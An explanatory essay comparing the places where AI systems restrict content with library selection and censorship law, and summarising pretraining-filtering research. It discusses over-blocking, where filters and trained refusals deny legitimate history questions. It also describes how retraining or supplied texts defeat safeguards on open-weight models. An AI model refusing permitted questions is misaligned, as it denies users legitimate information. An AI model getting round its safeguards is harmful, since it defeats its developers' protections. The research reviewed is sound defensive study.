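# Where to place content control in an AI system: training data, model, retrieval index or output

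## The places where an AI system can restrict content

Content control in an AI system means keeping the system from giving users certain material, such as instructions for a weapon, a private person's address, a retracted paper, or an episode of history that some company or government finds awkward. Several organisations build such a system in stages, and almost every stage has a control point, a place where somebody can restrict content. There are four main control points. A developer can leave documents out of the training data, the text from which a model learns. A developer can also train the model to decline certain requests or to lose certain knowledge. Whoever runs the index that the system searches can keep items out of it. A separate program can check requests and answers as they pass, and block some of them.

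University libraries can show all four places, because many now add an AI assistant to their discovery system, the search tool for finding articles, books and records. One such assistant is Primo Research Assistant, made by Ex Libris, a software company owned by Clarivate. According to Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant*, it runs on GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI language model. Suppose a student signs in and types, "What led to the My Lai massacre?"

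### One question, stage by stage

The model's developer gathered a corpus for it to learn from long before the student signed in. OpenAI does not publish the corpus behind GPT-4.1 Mini, but the Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models together with their data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), from which the developers drew a mix of about 6 trillion. They removed duplicates and repeated some of the better documents. Corpus curation, the choice of which documents enter the data, can therefore make a topic rarer without excluding it. If a developer left out everything on My Lai, a model working from its weights alone would give the student a vague answer or a guess, with no refusal or error message.

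The next place to restrict content is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from the corpus. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens. The developers followed it with a much shorter stage on data chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. Each stage has its own data, so developers can exclude content at either one.

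A model fresh from pretraining continues text, and only later training gives it a settled habit of answering questions or declining them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method in which people rate the model's answers and further training steers the model towards the kind they rated well. If the ratings favour declining certain requests, the result is trained refusal, which is part of the model and so is present wherever the model is used. The student would get a short, polite reply saying that the assistant cannot help. Developers can also attempt unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. If that worked, the student would get the same kind of vague answer that a gap in the training data produces.

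The next control point is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the application sends to the model with every question. Clarivate's *Guardrails for Responsible AI* describes prompts in the company's own products that tell the model to rely only on scholarly sources and that stop the tools from answering questions such as which electric vehicle to buy. An instruction to avoid accounts of atrocities could go in the same kind of prompt, and the student would probably see a short redirection to another topic.

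More than one party may write such instructions. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" with the model provider at the top, followed by the application developer, the deployer and the user, each working within the limits set above. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the top layer is a small set of hard rules that developers and users cannot override, alongside a larger set of defaults that they can. Anthropic likewise distinguishes between itself, the operators who build on its models, and end users. Most model providers keep their system prompts confidential, as Neumann and colleagues point out, and many models are instructed not to reveal them. The system prompt doesn't fit neatly into any of the four control points. An operator can rewrite it in a minute, much like a filter setting, but it works only because the model was trained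 to follow instructions, which it does imperfectly.

A runtime classifier may check the question before it reaches the model. This separate program labels requests or answers and can block them. Clarivate describes two layers of such filtering, one from the model's provider and one from the cloud company that hosts the model. Both layers check inputs and outputs.

If the question passes, the search begins. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that it first fetches documents from an index and then writes from them. Ex Libris sets out the steps:

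1. The model turns the student's question into a Boolean query, several variations of the question joined by OR.
2. The query goes to the Central Discovery Index, a very large store of records for scholarly material.
3. The software takes up to 30 of the top results and re-ranks them by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for the meaning of a text. It keeps five.
4. The model receives the abstracts of those five, with instructions to write an overview that refers to them.
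5. The overview and the sources go back to the student.

According to Ex Libris, the index that the assistant searches leaves out news content, retracted items, records with too little description, and anything from Elsevier, JSTOR, DataCite or Condé Nast. Nobody chose these exclusions to restrict material about massacres, but a student whose best source is a 1969 newspaper report or a history journal on JSTOR will not get it from the assistant. The student will see five other sources and a fluent overview instead. The JSTOR article remains in the library, and the University of Aberdeen's *AI-Powered Searching with Primo Research Assistant* tells students that the "View more results" link opens the ordinary search, which covers JSTOR and Elsevier.

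Retrieval also limits what the earlier restrictions can achieve. A model trained on no text about My Lai can still summarise five retrieved abstracts about it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that filtering the training data limits what a model learns but does not prevent it from using information that somebody supplies later.

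The output check comes last, when a classifier inspects the draft and may withhold it. The University of Aberdeen shows its students two screens that may appear after filtering, one with no AI response and one with only the five sources. The assistant's five steps suggest why there are two screens, since they include two calls to the model, one to build the search query and one to write the overview. A block on the first call would leave nothing to search with, while a block on the second would leave only the sources already found. The filter would also inspect the abstracts on the second call, so a historian's wording could trigger it even when the student's did not.

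### Why nobody can delete a document from the weights

A language model consists of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights. During training, a program gives the model some text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. A page about My Lai changes weights that pages about cooking and tax law also change.

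Training leaves a model with a set of tendencies. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, give the example of the word "Harry", which a model may follow with "Potter" or "Truman" according to the probabilities it has learned. They note that one can point to the particular 1s and 0s that make up a text file on a computer, but even the people who built a model usually cannot point to the ones that encode a particular text in it.

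The weights can still hold a text word for word. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. If the model gives every correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, and the software picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, the whole passage comes out about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). Researchers call this memorisation. At 0.5 per token, the passage would come out about once in a quadrillion tries. Even a memorised passage is not stored at a specific location in the weights.

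A retrieval index stores articles as separate records, so an operator can find and delete one article's record, then confirm with a search the same day that it is gone. The nearest equivalent for a model is to remove the article from the corpus and train a new model from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers treat this as the "gold standard" of removal, and that it is often prohibitively expensive. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, which they price at $2.75 million. That is the cost for a fairly small model whose developers had already worked out how to train it. A developer could handle many deletion requests in one run, but each request would then have to wait for the next run.

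*Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews work that offers a partial exception. Researchers located single factual associations, such as the link between Paris and France, and edited them directly. As the edits accumulate, the model's performance on other tasks slowly declines. A document may also contain hundreds of these associations and share most of them with other documents.

### Who holds each control point

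The library that offers the assistant to students has rather little control over its content. OpenAI chose the training data and trained the model. The assistant uses the model through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which has its own filters. Clarivate and Ex Libris write the application's prompts, choose some of the filter settings and decide what the assistant searches, though publishers also have a say in what it searches. The settings that Ex Libris documents for libraries cover whether to switch the assistant on (it is off by default), how to label it, whether to save search histories and which disclaimer to link to. A library can exclude certain e-books from its ordinary Primo search, but the assistant will still use them.

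All this describes a hosted model, which people can reach only through a provider's service. Anyone can download, run and retrain the weights of an open-weight model, though the release usually leaves out the training data. Lemley and Cooper stress how different the two are in use, since a hosted product adds prompt processing and output filters, and may withhold a text that the weights would readily produce. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without that processing or those filters.

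| Control point | Who holds it for a hosted model | What happens when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Model developer | The gaps remain, until someone trains the missing material in or supplies it through search |
| Trained refusal and unlearning | Model developer | Both remain until someone retrains or edits the weights |
| System prompt | Model developer, then application vendor | Whoever runs the model writes a new one |
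| Input and output classifiers | Model developer, cloud provider, vendor | They operate only if whoever runs the model installs them |
| Retrieval index | Vendor and publishers | It was never part of the weights; each operator picks an index |

A developer can open a closed model later but, as Tse and colleagues observe, cannot close an open one, which is a reason to release a model gradually. The Chinese developer Z.AI first had vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that platforms that distribute models, such as HuggingFace and GitHub, can also adopt terms of service for removing models that people have modified for harmful purposes, though removal does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

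Open weights remove some control, but they also transfer some to whoever runs the model. A library that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would write the system prompt, choose the classifiers and pick the index itself. Control of those three rows in the table would pass from distant companies to a library the student can visit.

### Four standards of comparison

Transparency is how far outsiders can learn that a restriction exists, what its rule is, and when it has been applied. They can learn the first two from a published list of excluded publishers, but the student would learn that the rule had just removed an article from their results only if the results page carried a notice.

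Contestability is how far an affected person can challenge a restriction and have it changed. That person may be the student, or the historian whose article the assistant never shows. Either needs somebody to complain to who has the power to act, and the chain of suppliers makes that difficult. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, notes that people downstream often have limited visibility into upstream processes. A complaint about My Lai might have to go from the library to Ex Libris and then to Microsoft or OpenAI. The assistant has a thumbs-down button, but nobody is obliged to reply to feedback given through such a button.

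Robustness is how well a restriction stands up to deliberate circumvention. At any control point, it depends heavily on what the person trying to get around the restriction can access. A user who can only type requests has to get past every layer of a hosted service and can do little except rephrase those requests. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model and run it without the classifiers. Tse and colleagues divide the potential users of an open-weight model into four tiers: ordinary users, who do not modify weights; skilled developers with a single machine and public tools; professional teams; and actors with resources close to the original developer's. Once a professional team has removed the safeguards and published the result, an ordinary user can download it. The useful measure for an open-weight model is therefore how much effort the most capable person willing to share the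 result would need to circumvent the restriction.

The last standard is collateral censorship, in which an intermediary suppresses other people's lawful speech to protect itself from liability or pressure. It overlaps with over-blocking, the restriction of content that the rule was not meant to cover, as when Clarivate's own tools blocked searches on genocide. Over-blocking is an error that can be counted, while collateral censorship describes an incentive. The company that runs the filter is blamed for a harmful answer, but most of the harm from a missing answer falls on the student.

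Adding layers of content control can stop more harmful requests, but it can also block more harmless ones. Bengio and colleagues recommend layers because a harmful request that gets past one safeguard may be stopped by another. As a hypothetical example of the drawback, if four filters each wrongly blocked 2% of legitimate history questions, and did so independently, nearly 8% of those questions would be blocked (1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078). Real filters probably make many of the same mistakes, which would lower the total but concentrate the wrongly blocked questions on the same few subjects, likely including massacres.

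## Selection, removal and suppression

A library may lack a history of the My Lai massacre because nobody bought one or because a librarian removed it from the shelf. Many people would call the removal censorship and the failure to buy ordinary selection. Similarly, leaving a document out of an AI system's training data can seem milder than blocking an answer about it. Librarians and judges have examined whether this distinction holds for books since at least the 1950s.

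### Asheim's distinction

Lester Asheim's *Not Censorship But Selection* (1953) gave American librarians their best-known answer to how selection differs from censorship. More than 50 years later, June Pinnell-Stevens still called it the definitive statement in *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace*. Asheim first set aside cases in which the law leaves a librarian no choice. US customs kept James Joyce's *Ulysses* out of the country until the courts cleared it in 1933, so librarians were not to blame for its absence before then. The hard case is when a librarian could legally stock a book but rejects it.

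He then put the objection to his own profession. One reader cannot get *Ulysses* because customs stopped it, another because a local pressure group forced it off the shelves, and another because the librarian decided not to buy it. All of them go home without the book. Why should only the librarian's decision count as selection? Asheim's answer runs in four steps:

1. Every library rejects books. No building or budget could take a copy of everything in print, so rejection alone cannot make someone a censor.
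2. The reach of the decision does not settle the matter. A librarian controls only one institution, but in a small town that may be the only place to find books. If reach were the test, a small-town library that passed over an expensive scholarly book would be censoring, and a big-city library that refused a book of minority political opinion would not. Asheim suspected that the reverse was true.
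3. The standards do not settle it either. Librarians weigh an author's sincerity, the quality of the writing, the likely effect on readers and the customs of the community, and censors appeal to all of these.
4. That leaves the way a person applies the standards. A selector looks for reasons to keep a book and judges it as a whole. A censor looks for reasons to reject it, and will settle for a single passage, or for the author's politics or nationality.

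Asheim argued that the acts differ even though the same book is missing after each. He compared a surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life with a sadistic doctor who amputates one from compulsion.

Asheim admitted that a censor can claim to be a selector, and concluded that one has to check what people say against what they do. He also considered a librarian a censor for turning down a book to avoid a fight that nobody has started yet, because the book's merits played no part in the decision. His test works less well for books that nobody considered. Most of the books missing from any library never came before a selector, so nobody looked for reasons to keep or reject them.

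### How American courts have drawn the line

The First Amendment limits governments, so the court cases concern public libraries and public schools and do not apply to private companies such as OpenAI or Clarivate. But the judges had to decide whether it matters at what stage a reader loses access to a book, and the same question applies to the four control points.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), students in New York State challenged a school board that had removed books from school libraries. Some board members had got lists of objectionable books at a conference of a conservative parents' group. The board appointed a committee of parents and staff, which reviewed eleven titles and recommended removing only two. The board removed nine and gave no reasons for overruling the committee. When lawyers asked for an example of the "anti-American" content the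 board had complained about, two members cited a novel that mentions George Washington owning slaves.

Justice William Brennan wrote that a board may not remove library books because it dislikes the ideas in them, if it would otherwise have kept the books. The students conceded that a board could remove books for pervasive vulgarity or educational unsuitability. Brennan applied the rule only to removing books, not to choosing which books to buy. Three other justices joined all or most of his opinion. A fifth, Byron White, agreed that a trial should establish the board's motive but saw no need to discuss the First Amendment yet, so no majority settled the constitutional question.

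Chief Justice Warren Burger, in dissent, asked why timing should matter. If the Constitution forbids a board to remove a certain book, he argued, it should also require the board to buy that book, which nobody believed. This argument is logically hard to answer. Justice Harry Blackmun, who voted with Brennan, also doubted that there was a theoretical difference between removing a book and failing to acquire it. But he saw a practical difference, which he took from Judge Newman of the appeals court. A library can have many reasons for not acquiring a book, most obviously a lack of money, but few legitimate reasons for removing one when it still has shelf space. Removal is therefore better evidence of a bad motive, even if it is no worse an act. Brennan similarly treated the board's procedure as evidence of motive, and remarked that the case would have been very different if the board had used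 a regular and unbiased review process.

Internet filters made the line harder to draw, because nobody chooses web pages one by one. A 2000 federal law required public libraries that took certain federal money for internet access to install software that blocks obscene images. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law six to three in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003). Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for four of the six, a plurality rather than a majority of the Court. A lower court had reasoned that libraries have less discretion over web pages than over books, because they review every book they buy but not every page they make available. Rehnquist thought the difference irrelevant and called the use of a filter "a collection decision, not a restraint on private speech." Most libraries already left pornography out of their print collections, and no library could sort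 the whole internet item by item, so he considered it reasonable to exclude whole categories.

Justice David Souter, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought a library that blocked adults from lawful material at its own terminals would be censoring. John Paul Stevens dissented on a narrower ground, as he would have let a local library choose to filter but would not have let Congress pressure every library to do so.

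The outcome depended heavily on how easily adults could get pages unblocked. Everyone agreed that the filters blocked many innocent pages. Rehnquist replied that an adult need only ask a librarian to unblock a page or switch the filter off, and the government's lawyer had told the Court that nobody would have to explain why. Anthony Kennedy and Stephen Breyer, who supplied the fifth and sixth votes, put more weight on this. Kennedy saw little to the case if librarians unblocked pages on request without significant delay, and left room for a new lawsuit if they did not. Breyer compared the request to asking for a book from closed stacks or from another library. Souter disagreed with these two justices largely about whether libraries would unblock pages readily. He wrote that he would not dissent if adults could get an unblocked terminal just by asking. He didn't believe they could, because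 the law permitted libraries to unblock without requiring it, and the trial court had found that unblocking might take days.

Stevens objected that readers are unlikely to know what a filter hides, so they cannot tell whether it is worth asking for access. A librarian who unblocks pages quickly does not fully solve this problem. He compared the law to one that kept much of a library's collection in unmarked, locked cabinets. The comparison is slightly inaccurate, because the software did show a notice when someone tried to open a blocked page, but it holds for pages that a reader had not heard of. Souter added that the filter companies kept their lists secret, so the libraries did not really know what they were blocking either.

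In *Little v. Llano County* (2025), the Fifth Circuit gave libraries even more freedom. Officials in a Texas county had removed 17 books from a public library after complaints about their contents, and a lower court had ordered some returned to the shelves. The full appeals court reversed that order by ten votes to seven and rejected the patrons' claim that the removals violated their right to receive information. Seven of the ten judges in the majority added that a library's choice of books is the government's own speech, which the Free Speech Clause does not regulate. Judge Kyle Duncan wrote in the opinion that libraries "curate their collections for expressive purposes."

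The law firm Cahill's *Fifth Circuit Holds That Government Speech Doctrine Applies to Public Library Book Removals* (2025) presents the government-speech theory as the court's holding. Eugene Volokh, on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), disagreed because only seven of the seventeen judges supported the theory, too few to make binding precedent. The patrons asked the Supreme Court to take the case in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), partly because the ruling conflicts with one from the Eighth Circuit. The Court declined in December 2025 without approving or rejecting the ruling, which therefore stands in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

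In those states, a reader who objects to a removal now has no more of a free-speech claim than one who objects that the library never bought the book. The officials' motive no longer matters either, so a library may remove a book because of its viewpoint, which Asheim would readily have called censorship. The two conclusions are compatible because the judges were deciding whether a reader can sue, while Asheim was deciding what the librarian had done.

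### Removal and suppression in a model

Engineers draw a different distinction, which Bogen and colleagues describe as removal versus suppression. Removal means that certain documents had no influence on the model's weights, which in practice requires training a model without them. Suppression means making certain outputs less likely, or catching them before the user sees them, whatever the weights contain. By this definition, trained refusal, output filters and most of the methods that researchers call unlearning are all suppression.

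Suppressing information does not guarantee its removal from the weights, and the model may still output it under unusual prompting. This matters if a law requires a company to delete someone's data.

Removal does not guarantee suppression, because a model generalises from whatever remains in its data. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training data excluded Disney's own unlicensed drawings of Mickey Mouse. It can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures included people's holiday photographs from places such as Disney World. Similarly, a model may produce a particular phone number after its developer has removed every document containing it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

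A developer could respond by removing more, but it is hard to know where to stop. Deleting only the official images of Spiderman would miss photographs of Halloween costumes, while deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would also remove unrelated material. Bogen and colleagues give the more serious example of a model that could derive formulas for toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, which few people would want to leave out of a model.

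Suppression also has the awkward requirement that part of the system must be able to recognise what it blocks. A filter that catches pictures of Spiderman has probably learned from pictures of Spiderman. Facebook ran into a version of this problem when it tried to stop people from sharing intimate images on its platform without the subjects' consent, and asked people to upload the images they wanted it to block. A company that wanted its assistant to avoid My Lai would likewise need a classifier that could recognise accounts of My Lai.

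### One book in four places

Four libraries could handle the same history of the massacre in different ways, each with a rough counterpart in an AI system. The first never acquires the book. The second buys it and later withdraws it. The third has it on the shelf but leaves it out of the catalogue. The fourth keeps it behind a desk and gives it to anyone who asks.

| What the library did | Nearest control point | Undoing it in the library | Undoing it in an AI system |
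|---|---|---|---|
| Never acquired the book | Training data | Buy a copy | Train the model on the text, or supply the text through search |
| Withdrew it | Unlearning | Reshelve it or buy another copy | Go back to the earlier weights, if the developer kept them |
| Left it out of the catalogue | Retrieval index | Add a record | Add a record |
| Kept it behind a desk | Runtime classifier | The reader asks | Whoever holds the filter changes its settings |

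The place where access to a book fails does not determine the library's intention, which Asheim and Brennan both treated as decisive. The four libraries may have had a small budget, a mouldy copy, a cataloguing backlog and a problem with theft, or each may have had a trustee who preferred that nobody read about the massacre. The evidence of intention does vary with the place. Somebody had to pick out this particular book to withdraw it or put it behind a desk, whereas the library that never acquired it also failed to acquire millions of others.

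Automation weakens that evidence further. When a program drops documents from a corpus of trillions of tokens, probably nobody has an intention about any particular book, so one can only ask about the intention behind the rule. Part of Asheim's test still applies to the rule. Asheim thought censors typically judge a work by isolated parts, and a filter that rejects a page for a few key words, as the filters of 2003 did, does the same even if its programmer had good motives.

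Reversibility varies with place, as the table shows, but it measures how hard a mistake is to correct and is a poor guide to what kind of act the exclusion was. A librarian who hides a book from the catalogue for political reasons has done something worse than one who could not afford it, even though adding a record is cheaper than buying a book. It also matters who can reverse the exclusion, and of the four libraries, only the one with the desk lets the reader do so.

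Burger thought it important that the New York students could still find the books in bookshops and public libraries. Blackmun gave this less weight, writing that a state that excluded "anti-American" books from its public libraries would face difficult constitutional problems even if local bookshops sold them. Availability elsewhere doesn't distinguish between the four libraries, since the same bookshop is across the street from each. It matters more for AI systems, because many products can share one model. A gap in the training data of GPT-4.1 Mini affects every application that relies on that model's own knowledge, so a student who tries a second assistant may be using the same model again. The items that Ex Libris leaves out affect only the tools that search its index. This wider effect is arguably the best reason to hold restrictions on training data to a stricter standard than restrictions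 at later stages.

The last criterion is whether the reader can notice the gap. If the library never acquired a book or has withdrawn it, a reader who knows the title can look it up, learn that the library doesn't have it, and order it from elsewhere. If the book is on the shelf without a catalogue record, the same search leads the reader to conclude wrongly that the library doesn't have it. Keeping the book at the desk is the most open of the four arrangements if the record tells readers to ask there, but without a record it is equivalent to Stevens's locked cabinet. The motive doesn't matter, because a cataloguing backlog misleads readers as much as a political decision would.

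Asheim was right to look at the reasons for an exclusion, because where it happens in the system does not by itself turn selection into censorship. But those reasons are mostly hidden from readers, and the place of an exclusion affects how much readers can infer, how many of them it reaches and whether they can do anything about it.

### Where the matches fail

Choosing training data differs from library acquisition in its starting point. A library starts with empty shelves and adds books, while the developer of a large language model typically starts with a huge copy of the public web and removes documents. Leaving a document out is therefore often closer to the filtering of 2003 than to not buying a book. Archives that a developer must pay to license are more like ordinary acquisitions. The missing book may also leave less of a gap than it would in a library, because the model can learn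 much of its contents from reviews, quotations and rival histories.

Unlearning is less precise and harder to verify than withdrawing a book from a library. Bogen and colleagues warn that it can change a model's answers to questions that seem unrelated. They also warn that researchers usually judge its success by prompting the model and reading the outputs, which cannot establish that the information has left the weights.

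Excluding content from the retrieval index is the closest match to suppressing a catalogue record, since the JSTOR articles missing from Primo Research Assistant are still in the library. But a reader can find an uncatalogued book by browsing the shelves, while an assistant with no second search has no other way to find an excluded article. A catalogue also contains only records, whereas the model may have learned the article's claims in training and may repeat them without being able to cite it.

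The runtime classifier differs from the desk because it usually has no librarian behind it. Kennedy and Breyer accepted filters on the understanding that a person nearby would lift them on request. A student whose question about My Lai sets off a filter in Primo Research Assistant can reword the question or leave feedback, but the library's staff cannot lift the filter and can only send the student back to the ordinary search. Trained refusal is even less like any of the four libraries, since it resembles a librarian who has read the book, has no copy to lend and declines to discuss it.

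## Leaving material out of the training data

A developer who wants to keep knowledge of a subject out of a model must first find the documents about it, and a training corpus is too big for people to read. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used software to search about 410 million web pages for sensitive virology, then trained models without it. They wanted to know whether such a model would still lack that knowledge after someone downloaded it and trained it on the missing material. The team, most of whom work at the research group EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

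### How a filter works

The filter's target was "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts about viruses and laboratory methods that are harmless in themselves but close to what somebody building a weapon would need. The pipeline had five steps:

1. **Keyword list.** A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 research papers on sensitive topics. The researchers kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in their collection of biology papers. That left 6,178 terms.
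2. **Keyword screen.** A document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. About 92% of documents passed this way.
3. **Classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, gave each flagged document a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be on the target subject.
4. **Threshold and removal.** The software dropped every document that scored above a chosen number.
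5. **Replacement.** The researchers filled the gap, so that filtered and unfiltered models would train on the same amount of text. They used flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific writing roughly steady, and repeated a little of the remaining corpus.

The keyword screen is crude. Its terms include "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", so an ordinary newspaper article about vaccines could easily contain two of them and be flagged. The classifier is meant to keep such articles in the training data. A version of the pipeline that uses less computing leaves out the classifier and drops everything the keywords flag. The full version added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

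### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the keyword screen flags 1,000 documents, and 100 of them really are about the target subject. Three thresholds might give these (invented) results:

| Threshold | Target documents removed | Target documents missed | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 98 | 2 | 450 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 catches 13 more target documents but also removes 400 more harmless ones. Recall, the share of target documents that the filter catches, rises from 85% to 98%. Precision, the share of removed documents that are target documents, falls from 63% to 18%.

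O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in the short final stage of training, compared with 2% at a threshold of 0.5 and 9.4% with the keyword screen alone. In the main corpus, the keyword screen removed 8.4% of documents, and the classifier removed 0.9% at a threshold of 0.5. If a score of roughly 0.5 marks the start of the target subject, nearly nine in ten of the documents that the keyword screen removed from the main corpus were about something else.

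OpenAI made a similar choice for its image generator DALL·E 2, filtering violent and sexual pictures out of the training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) explains that a developer can always teach a model more later, but making a model forget is much harder. The filtering removed about 5% of OpenAI's images, most of which didn't break any rule.

A classifier's test score is an unreliable guide to how well it will filter a real corpus. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given a written definition of harmful content, scored best. It was too expensive to run on everything, so the researchers tried using it to check documents that a smaller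 classifier had flagged. The model they trained on the filtered data answered weapons questions slightly more accurately than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect this happened because the test documents, which a language model had generated, were too different from real web pages.

The smaller classifier worked better alone. Accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%, and other abilities showed no significant loss. Anthropic correctly describes this as a 33% reduction relative to chance, which means the model kept two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues left open how quickly retraining would restore the lost third.

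### What Deep Ignorance found

O'Brien and colleagues tested retraining by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from the unfiltered corpus. A "strong filter" model learned from a corpus that excluded every document the keywords flagged. A "weak filter" model used the same main corpus as the strong one, but its final stage of training included some flagged documents that the classifier had cleared.

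The standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model never sees the four options together, and the software checks which one the model assigns the highest probability.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
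|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat questions, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge across school and university subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, but they stayed above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because they still used shortcuts the researchers had not removed. Filtering hardly changed the general scores. The weak filter's higher average comes largely from one reading test, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

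The rival approach was circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining. It trains the model to scramble its internal signals when it processes text on the target subject, and to process other text as before. The two approaches were about equally good on ordinary questions. Circuit breaking did a little better on multiple choice, and filtering did a little better when the answer options were hidden.

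Filtering survived retraining better than circuit breaking did. Even harmless further training on Wikipedia text, of the kind any company might do to adapt a model, quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. The researchers then trained the models directly on sensitive papers for 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights), or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this, and withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the post-training safeguards. Filtering did worse against one attack, which manipulates the model's internal signals while it answers multiple-choice questions. Using both safeguards together gave the best protection overall.

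O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not much. The attack ran for about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to do that could run it for longer. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training material, since the benchmark and its collection of papers cost more than $200,000 to make. This is plausible for weapons research, but not for subjects with a large public literature, such as My Lai, because anyone could get the training text from a library.

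The models are also small and rather weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model got half the standard biothreat questions right. Nobody has published a comparable test on a leading model.

### Knowledge that arrives later

Filtering's main weakness is that a model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues asked models 1,000 questions drawn from the abstracts of biology papers, with and without the abstract in the prompt, and even the filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking helped because it impairs the model's handling of the subject wherever the text comes from. But no safeguard or combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both retraining and a supplied text.

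How much this weakness matters depends on who can find the text. If a search tool can fetch a paper, the person using it can probably fetch it too, and O'Brien and colleagues think the model then adds little. But a patient, fluent explanation of a difficult paper still seems to be of some help to a novice. The weakness may even be useful in a hosted model, because the provider could let only vetted researchers connect the model to a restricted database.

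### Why toxic text is different

Developers often filter out insults and hate speech too, but the evidence for doing so is less favourable. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion weights on clean web text mixed with increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They then scored the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100.

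Without further treatment, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean one, scoring 49.5 against 41.4. Li and colleagues then steered both models, shifting their internal signals away from toxicity as they wrote. Light steering lowered the clean model's score to 36.3 and the 4chan model's to 16.3, and the two predicted ordinary text almost equally well. Training on pairs of better and worse answers gave a similar result, with scores of 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the 4chan model. Ordinary training on good examples gave the 4chan model only a slight advantage. The benefit of steering shrank when 4chan text made up more than about 10% of the training data.

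Their explanation is that a model trained on little toxic text has no clear internal representation of toxicity. The signals for toxicity overlap with those for unrelated things, so suppressing toxicity damages those too. Training on more examples makes toxicity easier to isolate and therefore to remove.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile this with *Deep Ignorance*, which it seems to contradict. They hypothesise that filtering won't prevent a tendency such as insulting people, because it takes no precise knowledge and a model can pick it up from almost any text. Filtering can work on a precise fact, such as how a particular virus spreads, because it comes from a small number of documents. Later work on medical knowledge fits this hypothesis. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that models trained without medical text learned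 to decline medical questions better than unfiltered models did, which suggests that a model can recognise a medical question without knowing medicine.

### Finer cuts and removable parts

A filter that keeps or drops whole documents will make mistakes, because a sensitive paragraph may appear in an otherwise harmless article. Models can also learn from very little text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from supposedly English pages that quoted occasional French sentences.

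They therefore filtered individual tokens. In one version, the marked tokens stay in the model's input but it isn't trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaces them. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about one 30th.

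Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, took a different approach called knowledge localization. They left the sensitive text in the corpus and controlled where the model stored what it learned. They reserved a small group of weights for the target subject. Training on text labelled as sensitive could change only those weights, which the researchers set to zero afterwards.

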